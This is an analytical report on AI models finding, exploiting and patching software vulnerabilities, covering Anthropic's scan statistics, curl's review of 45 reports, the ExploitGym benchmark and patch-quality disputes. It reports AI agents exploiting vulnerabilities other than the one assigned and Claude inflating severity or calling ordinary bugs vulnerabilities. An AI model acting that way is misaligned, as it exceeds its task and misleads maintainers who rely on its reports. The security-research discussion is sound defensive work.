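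Between May 22 and November 2, the number of candidates rose by 14,947 and the number of reports by 3,491. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than four years to report the remaining 32,879 candidates. The actual time would be shorter, since many candidates will fail review or turn out to be duplicates. The May count covered only candidates from Mythos Preview, while the November count includes those from other Claude models.

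Much of the growth came in the last few weeks. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By November 2, Claude had added almost 9,000 candidates, while the firms had completed only a few hundred more reviews.

### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

The 6,009 "valid" findings include flaws that someone had already reported, as well as real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the affected code. Anthropic counts these as valid because it relies on the firms' verdicts at this stage and learns only later what the maintainers think. It acknowledges that the firms may sometimes be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

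The 94.2% is therefore how often, in the firms' judgment, Claude described a real defect. It is too high as an estimate of how often a maintainer learns of a new vulnerability worth fixing. Results from curl, a widely used download tool, suggest how large the difference can be.

Curl's maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October 2026 to get around the shortage of human reviewers. Enrolled projects receive Claude's reports with no human check. Anthropic first had penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find weaknesses, assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid, so by that count 99% of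 the findings were real.

On November 5, curl received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them. Stenberg is curl's lead developer and had also written about an earlier, smaller set of findings from Mythos, which VulnCheck later summarized. The two sets compare as follows:

| Curl maintainers' verdict | Earlier Mythos findings | OSS Scanner, November |
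|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

In November the maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described real problems, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But they accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities, and rated all five low in severity. The scan's accuracy therefore depends on whether the aim was to find defects or vulnerabilities.

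Security researchers have examined curl for years, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most projects. Its maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Claude rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, whereas the penetration testers had looked only at findings rated high or critical. The stricter standard probably explains only part of the result, however. The maintainers classed 80% of these reports as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports they had received earlier in 2026.

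Stenberg concludes that the reports are high in quality but far too often classify bugs as vulnerabilities. He adds that the problems tend to be theoretical, because no user had ever run into them. That is usually a weak argument against a security report, since attackers deliberately create conditions that ordinary users never meet. But in this case the maintainers had considered the possible harm and found little.

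One of the four mistaken reports had the issue backward, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

### Disagreement about severity

Claude also tends to rate real vulnerabilities as more serious than maintainers do. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the two sets of ratings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of its findings. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

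These figures limit how often maintainers could have agreed with Claude's high and critical ratings. Agreement would be greatest if Claude had also rated every one of the maintainers' 51.3% high or critical. The maintainers would then have agreed with

51.3 ÷ 91.5 ≈ 56%

of Claude's ratings. Agreement would be lowest if the 8.5% that Claude rated lower were all findings that maintainers rated high or critical. That would leave

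(51.3 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5 ≈ 47%.

Reviewers have confirmed roughly half to three-fifths of AI models' "high" and "critical" severity ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, the outside firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with the severity of 1,094 (62.4%). Echo's testing confirmed 56% of its three models' high and critical ratings.

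The gap in the ledger may understate the disagreement. Maintainers usually rate severity when they publish an advisory, so a finding they dismissed is unlikely to have a rating from them. However, maintainers know best how people use their software but aren't neutral judges, because a high rating commits them to urgent work and may embarrass the project.

Garrity suspects that Claude gives a generic severity rating instead of following instructions from a severity specialist. This is hard to check because the ledger omits the inputs to CVSS, the standard formula for severity scores. These inputs include how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attack requires and how much harm it could do. With them, an outsider could see whether Claude exaggerates the harm or overlooks obstacles to the attack.

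In May, Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, the largest number to come out of Project Glasswing. If that count relies partly on Claude's own severity ratings, independent reviewers would probably downgrade a sizable share of the vulnerabilities.

### Why maintainers have patched so few

When Anthropic published its first results, it knew of patches for 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported in open-source software. Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and suspected something was wrong with the data.

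Anthropic had offered three explanations two weeks earlier. First, many reports were recent, and the company's policy is generally to give maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patches and may miss some. Third, maintainers had too much work. Several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

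The first explanation has become weaker. By November 2, maintainers had had at least 164 days to deal with the 1,596 reports that Anthropic sent before May 22. Even if all 629 known patches were for those early reports, they would cover only

629 ÷ 1,596 ≈ 39%.

Some of the early reports later turned out to be duplicates, and removing them would raise the percentage. But unless Anthropic removed a very large share of the early reports, many had gone well past 90 days without a known patch.

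Anthropic also reported in May that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs that had already been patched, it could be too low so early in the program, because it leaves out those that maintainers were slow to fix.

Overwork remains a plausible explanation for the low patch rate among volunteer projects, and results from a better-staffed organization support it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Its engineers presumably considered those vulnerabilities real. The low patch rate among volunteer projects is therefore only weak evidence that Claude's findings are false.

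### Figures that outsiders can't fully check

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details that Schneier wanted, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the finding's full details. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries in November.

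A hash can prove that Anthropic wrote a description before a certain date, but not that the description is correct or that the undisclosed flaws are as serious as those already public.

Only a small, uneven sample of Anthropic's findings is public so far. Maintainers and other authorities have issued 230 CVE identifiers for them, and the dashboard lists about 95. About two-thirds of the listed flaws are memory errors, and nearly half are in four programs: wolfSSL, FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark. A few are serious. One flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, could have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since fixed it.

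The list also includes flaws in login checks and permissions, but it provides much more evidence about memory errors than about broken application rules.

Garrity found that the published totals didn't match. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger's main list had 82 CVE identifiers, but its separate CVE list had 70. In June, Garrity had found a similar mismatch, with 27 fixed findings in the ledger and 88 published advisories in the accompanying announcement.

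Timing may explain some of this. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, and it updated the ledger only occasionally. A patched flaw could therefore appear in the dashboard's total before the ledger showed it as fixed. Garrity thinks Anthropic may have used AI to compile the ledger and not reviewed it enough.

In its November update, Anthropic corrected another error. Many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. It stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, and three totals fell below their October levels, including the number of reports to maintainers. The November totals are therefore more trustworthy than earlier ones, but the correction doesn't explain the September gap between 421 and 202.

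Garrity also questioned Anthropic's confirmation rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This criticism is weaker because Anthropic withdraws entries for real flaws if they turn out to be already known or if an edit to the description produces a new hash. The comparison does show that the number of confirmed findings is a poor measure of how much new information maintainers receive.

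Slow reporting leads to more duplicate reports, because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. AISLE, the startup that tested small models on Anthropic's examples, had also found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

### The work of reading reports

Even a correct report takes up maintainers' time, whether or not the problem is important. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a program for processing images, estimates that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, curl's 45 reports would have taken 22.5 to 45 hours to read, or 4.5 to 9 hours for each confirmed vulnerability, not including the time to write fixes.

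The estimate is rough because curl's reports may be longer or shorter than ImageMagick's. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are always very long, even for simple issues, and that people still write better ones. Two weeks after the email arrived, curl had yet to fix 11 of the 41 real problems or look at 23 ordinary bugs that Anthropic had listed separately. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

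Curl has long had trouble with AI-written reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), it stopped paying rewards for reported flaws to discourage worthless reports. It also stopped accepting reports through HackerOne, but returned a month later because GitHub and email had worked less well. Other projects are receiving more reports too. Evans's *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026) describes record use of GitHub's private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

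Some maintainers think AI reports have improved. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately. OpenSSL is security software backed by a company, so it may be better prepared for such reports than a small volunteer project.

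Anthropic offers OSS Scanner only to established projects, and recommends it for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. In August it also announced $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for scanning and drafting fixes, but they don't directly give volunteers more time to check the results.

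### Checking findings before maintainers see them

In a pilot, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a system called Codename MDASH on six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, and had their own staff check its findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports.

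A Microsoft model did the first scan, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining issues by hand and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes to users, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

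If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the raw findings became reports. Many of the rest may have been real flaws that were duplicates or too minor to report. The pilot's reviewers could easily have reported a much larger but misleading number by counting raw findings.

Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws from the pilot, compared with 12.4% of those that Anthropic reported. Human checking and suggested fixes probably helped. But the pilot had only six projects, which had all received support from a GitHub security fund, while Anthropic sent reports to 680. The pilot's maintainers may have had more time or felt more obliged to respond. To measure the effect of the checking, GitHub would have to send similar projects a mixture of checked and unchecked reports.

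Microsoft has also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports that led to 33 CVE identifiers and 38 accepted fixes. For eight of the flaws, the researchers demonstrated that a user already on the machine could gain full control of it. Such a demonstration is much stronger evidence of a serious flaw than a model's severity rating, and it leaves maintainers less to investigate.

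### How many flaws the scans missed

A scan of real software can show how many of the reported flaws are real, but it can't directly show how many flaws were missed. Microsoft tried to measure this by testing MDASH on past vulnerabilities in its own software. InfoQ (2026) reports that MDASH found 96% of those in a Windows component that handles log files and 100% of those in one that handles network traffic.

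These figures probably overstate how much MDASH would find in new code, because the models may have seen some of the historical flaws in training, and those flaws may be easier to find than undiscovered ones. Microsoft also chose the components, so the test didn't require searching all of Windows. The percentages leave out false alarms.

Results from Firefox suggest that a successful scan can still miss many flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity. Two Firefox versions later, Mozilla found 271 with Mythos Preview. The first search probably missed far more than it found, since it seems unlikely that developers introduced most of those 271 flaws in the meantime.

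The comparison between the two models is imperfect because Mozilla's later work may have covered more of the code, used more computing power and benefited from experience with the first search. The count of 271 flaws also doesn't show how many Mythos Preview missed. Anthropic expects its own scans to miss some, since OSS Scanner's repeat scans look for both new flaws and ones that earlier scans overlooked.

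Overlap between two separate searches can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one search of a program finds 60 flaws, another finds 40, and eight flaws appear in both. The second search found 8 of the first search's 60. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the program, the total would be about

60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300.

The two searches together found 92, so about 208 would remain. In practice, both searches tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The published counts of duplicates can't be used for this calculation, because they combine flaws that other people had reported with flaws that Claude had found twice.

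### Chosen projects and missing comparisons

The organizations running these scans also chose which software to scan. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service favors projects that many people depend on and that attackers can reach remotely. Anthropic also considers a project's age, popularity and importance to security. These criteria are sensible for preventing harm, but the projects they select don't represent software in general. Widely used projects may have fewer easy-to-find flaws than obscure ones because more people have already searched them.

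The number of reports a project has received is also a poor measure of its security. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects but had sent reports to only 281. The others may have had few flaws, or their findings may still have been awaiting review.

None of these programs gave human experts the same code, time and money as the models. The Firefox results come closest to a comparison. Opus 4.6 found 14 high-severity flaws in two weeks, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. This is good evidence that the model found serious flaws quickly. But finding flaws was only part of what Mozilla's engineers did that year, and a dedicated two-week search by human experts might also have found far more than usual.

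Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, including 400 of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gives no figures for either. Curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of OSS Scanner's reports, below the project's average confirmation rate for 2026. Many people who send reports to curl now use AI models themselves, so that average isn't a human baseline.

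## From a reported vulnerability to a fix or an attack

A newly found vulnerability does harm only when an attacker uses it against someone who hasn't installed a fix, and few vulnerabilities are used this way. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combined two lists of vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, 1,061 in all, and reported confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%). By then, Anthropic's findings had led to 126 published CVE records, and attackers had used one of those flaws.

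### What has to happen before a flaw does harm

An attacker first has to reach the flawed code. If that code runs only in a rarely used setting, or only for someone who already controls the machine, an outsider gains nothing from the flaw. Garrity notes that maintainers can judge whether an attacker could reach the code, and whether the flaw falls outside the project's security boundary, meaning the project never promised to prevent the behavior.

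The attacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit. Some memory errors can only crash a program, while others let an attacker run code. Operating systems and browsers also have defenses that make exploits harder to build, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses.

Whether finding a flaw lowers or raises the risk also depends on who learns of it first. A maintainer can release a fix before any attack, whereas an attacker can use the flaw while no fix exists. The same model could get the same benchmark score for finding the flaw in either case.

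Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Finding many flaws can lead to less harm than finding one. A company that finds 500 flaws in its own product and gets the fixes installed before anyone else notices has made its customers safer, whereas a criminal group that knows of one unpatched flaw in a popular firewall could break into thousands of networks.

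### Exploits for 898 known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can turn a known flaw into an exploit. It uses 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 in the V8 browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Within two hours, it must gain the ability to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and prove this by retrieving a hidden string. A model-based judge then checks that the agent used the intended flaw.

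In the main test, the researchers switched off the standard defenses. They then switched the defenses on and had each model retry the flaws it had exploited. The last column shows how many it could still exploit.

| Model | All flaws (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | With defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
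| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the flaws, but only 5.0% with the defenses on. The 5.0% figure is more relevant to real attacks because these defenses are widely used. It may be slightly too low, since the models didn't retry flaws they had failed to exploit the first time, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds.

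Neither percentage shows how often a model succeeds when success is possible, because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws an attacker could exploit. All the models together, including some six-hour runs, exploited 239 of them with defenses off. Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws was therefore somewhere between

157 ÷ 898 ≈ 17%

and

157 ÷ 239 ≈ 66%.

The agents also often took control without using the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string 226 times, but the judge rejected 69 of these successes because the agent had used a different vulnerability. It rejected 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successes for the same reason. Sometimes an agent decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the code for another. This supports the view that models can combine discovery with exploitation, although some of the other flaws may already have been public, since the software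 versions were old. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the main score is more useful to a defender who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 may be a little smaller than it looks. Two judges, one using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.6, checked most models' successes, but only the Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's. In a comparison with human reviewers, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong.

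GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, including the tasks it failed, so each successful exploit cost about

898 × $34.55 ÷ 120 ≈ $259.

The researchers had special access with the safeguards off, so an ordinary customer couldn't have obtained exploits at that price. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit. The filters blocked it before its first command in 88.2% of cases.

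These scores probably understate what AI can do now. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits after two, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes. Newer models are also much better at related work. On Irregular's tests of real products, GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5.

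### The dispute over AI-written patches

AI can also help a maintainer write a fix before attackers have a working exploit. Researchers disagree about how often such fixes are good enough. In August, the password-manager company 1Password published a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. It covers six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The official fix for each involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

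All six flaws had become public between March and May 2026. Hoodlet said in an interview with Bressers that the team wanted flaws too recent for the models to have memorized the fixes (*Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, 2026).

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, under varying instructions and with varying freedom to test their work. The researchers left out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

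- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and left the rest of the program's behavior intact.
- 20.1% fixed it without creating a new security problem, but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, replied in September that the benchmark was misleading. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide for developers, summarizes its objections that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and that the models used default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit that came with the task. This count, too, leaves out patches that seemed to copy the official fix.

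Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw in three ways and the supplied exploit uses one of them. A patch that closes only that one blocks the exploit and counts toward the 86%. To count toward the 26.0%, a patch must close all the known ways, add no new vulnerability and leave the program working as before.

If the patches that Trail of Bits counted are typical of the whole set, the difference can be divided up. About 46% of all patches (26.0% plus 20.1%) fixed the flaw securely, and these should all have blocked the exploit. That leaves

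86% − 46% = 40%

that blocked the exploit but left another way in or created a new vulnerability. Trail of Bits itself warns that blocking one exploit isn't a full repair, so 86% is much too high as a rate of successful fixes.

PatchBench showed a similar gap between stopping a crash and repairing the flaw behind it. Wheeler reports that the best agent fully repaired 59% of the 213 flaws, and that no agent could repair 67 of them.

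The misleading prompts explain only a small part of 1Password's low figure. Even with only correct information, the models succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. More reasoning and better testing might have raised the 31% rate. In an October update, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

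The small sample is a more serious weakness. Thousands of patches give a precise result for these six vulnerabilities, but success varied so widely between them that a different six could have produced a very different average. All six were also chosen for being hard to fix. For both reasons, the 26.0% is not a general success rate for AI-written patches. By comparison, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts on CWE-bench's planted flaws.

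The study also does not show that people would do better. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a critical blog post, points out that the paper never measures how often human developers write a complete fix. In the two projects where the first human fix could be checked, that fix was defective. Two cases are far too few to estimate a human success rate, but they are a good reason not to assume it is close to 100%.

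*FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) also criticizes the paper for arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier work, including Meta's benchmark for AI patches. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a program to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and 1Password's paper criticizes two patches from that program. Trail of Bits engineers proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the program's first week, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

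A patch that blocks one known exploit can be useful when attackers are already using that exploit and the full fix will take days. It is a poor final fix because attackers can look for another way to reach the flaw. Even among the patches that 1Password counted as fixing a vulnerability, more than a third only blocked the route to an unsafe operation and left the operation in place.

AI-written patches are cheap to produce but take a lot of work to check. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated checks. The 1Password researchers argue that someone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written the fix. This would make AI patches least useful for the hardest flaws. Many flaws need a change in only one place, and a reviewer can check patches for those much faster.

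### How long owners take to install fixes

A correct fix protects only the systems that have it installed. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time organizations took to install fixes rose from 32 days a year earlier (Tenable, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026) to 43 days (Simulint, *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, 2026).

Verizon also found that organizations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, down from 38%. At the same time, exploited vulnerabilities became the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, compared with about 20% the year before.

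Tenable, which contributed data to the study, reports that organizations had many more urgent flaws to fix than in the previous year, so slower patching doesn't necessarily mean that they became more careless. A security team that fixes the same number of flaws each month will fall behind if the number of new ones grows.

AI could make this problem worse even if only defenders use it to search for flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades and software makers release many urgent fixes. Each fix removes a flaw an attacker might have found anyway, but it also draws attention to the flaw while many systems are still exposed. According to eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning*, the agency advises organizations to start with internet-facing systems, turn on automatic updates where they can, and replace old systems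 that can't receive fixes.

### Attacks on unknown and published flaws

If AI were helping attackers discover new flaws, more attacks should start before a flaw becomes public, whereas if it were helping them build exploits faster, attacks should come sooner after publication. VulnCheck's data help separate these effects because they include the dates when a CVE record and the first evidence of an attack appeared.

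VulnCheck found evidence of first-time exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used about 29% of the 2025 group on or before the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024, as Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4%. In numbers of vulnerabilities, that is

2025: 884 × 0.29 ≈ 256, or 128 per half-year

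first half of 2026: 495 × 0.234 ≈ 116.

The number of flaws that attackers first used after publication rose from an average of 314 per half-year to 379, which accounts for the whole increase in exploited flaws. This is evidence against a wave of AI-discovered zero-days in early 2026, but it isn't conclusive, because an unknown flaw enters the data only after someone notices an attack. Some flaws attacked before publication also aren't zero-days, because vendors sometimes release a fix before the CVE record appears.

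Attacks on published flaws seem to be coming sooner. The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But about 200 flaws had evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), so the fall in the median doesn't show a surge in these early attacks.

Part of the fall could have happened without attackers getting faster. The number of published CVE records grew by 45% in six months, so attackers had a larger number of recent flaws to choose from. If they picked targets at random, the typical exploited flaw would be younger.

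The earliest attacks do their damage before a typical organization has installed the fix, even though the median time to an attack is 80 days and organizations typically install fixes in 43. A recent CISA directive, described by Garrity, calls for fixes within as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a sharper change than VulnCheck. It counted 146 newly disclosed high- or critical-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and found that flaws entered CISA's catalogue sooner after publication. Some of the difference from VulnCheck may arise because Rapid7 looked only at the more severe flaws. Attacks could shift toward those flaws while the total number of early attacks stays the same.

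CISA's catalogue is also a limited measure of attackers' speed, because the date a flaw enters it depends on when CISA learns of and confirms an attack. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. CISA had added only 12 of those 61 to its catalogue.

### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. It bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing systems over the web, though the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the vendor, which issued a fix.

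This exploit has caused no confirmed harm. Google says it may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack too.

Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. Its published evidence is mostly about the exploit, which contained long teaching-style comments, an invented severity score and very tidy formatting, all typical of code written by language models. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google may have other evidence, but it shared little about the attackers or their target (O'Brien, 2026).

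The flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind that CyberGym doesn't cover. The Google researchers argue that language models are well suited to finding such flaws because they can compare what a developer intended with what the code does.

Google has seen more use of AI on flaws that are already public. A North Korean group that Google calls APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. In November, Google reported a system that wrote and launched exploits without human input. Markovic (2026) notes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the flaws the system exploited already had patches. These attacks would fail against anyone who had installed the patches, but with a median delay of 43 days, many organizations would still be exposed.

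### How much of the change comes from AI

Garrity concludes that AI's effect on attacks has so far been "real but modest" and that the warnings have been overhyped. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they discover. Garrity's data end in June, so some of the disagreement could reflect later events.

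Garrity mainly argues that attackers use AI-found flaws about as rarely as others. The 1.3% for AI-found flaws is close to the 1.4% ratio for all flaws in the first half of 2026, which was down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). But the 1.3% is the share of a fixed list of flaws that attackers have used so far, while the 1.4% divides the number of flaws that attackers first used in those six months, including ones published years earlier, by the number of CVE records published in the same period. The share of recently published flaws that attackers have already used is probably lower than 1.4%, so AI-found flaws may be somewhat more likely to attract attacks than other new flaws.

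That wouldn't mean that AI finds more dangerous flaws, because companies have mostly used AI on popular software, which attackers also prefer. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 exploited flaws. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.8% to 2.2%.

Neither percentage is enough to tell whether AI helps attackers find flaws. The 1,061 flaws are on the lists because someone publicly credited AI with finding them. Criminals have no reason to do that, so the lists show what happened to flaws found mainly by defenders. A zero-day that an attacker found with AI would normally appear in the statistics as an ordinary exploited flaw.

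Several other trends have causes unrelated to AI. A third of the flaws newly exploited in early 2026 were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, which attackers have targeted for years. Companies that specialize in WordPress security have also reported far more of these flaws since 2024, which raises the totals. The doubling Rapid7 reported happened in 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it can't be due to the models that raised the most alarm. Earlier models may have contributed, but the count of exploited flaws doesn't show how attackers made their exploits.

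AI has had a clearer effect on public exploit code, though not always a dangerous one. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE identifiers, 16.5% more than the equivalent figure a year earlier. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. Attackers have to sort through that code, as do defenders trying to decide which flaws are urgent.

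The evidence that AI has sped up attacks is stronger for published flaws than for unknown ones, but it still consists mainly of individual cases. Investigators can sometimes recognize AI-written code by its style, but an attacker can remove the comments and neat formatting that gave the criminals away in May. The documented cases are therefore a minimum, and there is no reliable estimate of the total.

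## How developers and governments use the results to judge risk

AI developers use cyber tests partly to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. The largest developers publish frameworks that define dangerous levels of ability and state what the company must do when a model reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, but still released it, with stronger safeguards and limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

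### What the frameworks count as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it considers the risks small enough. At Critical, it also has to protect the model during development, whatever its plans for release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many critical, real-world systems that are hardened (given extra defenses against attack), and to build working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

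Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines danger by uplift, meaning how much a model helps attackers compared with what they could do without generative AI. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The level's definition doesn't mention zero-days, hardened software or whether the model can work without human help.

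A model could meet one definition but not the other. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in large codebases, but a skilled person has to turn each flaw into an exploit. It wouldn't meet OpenAI's first condition for Critical, yet it could reach Google DeepMind's level if it saved attackers enough work.

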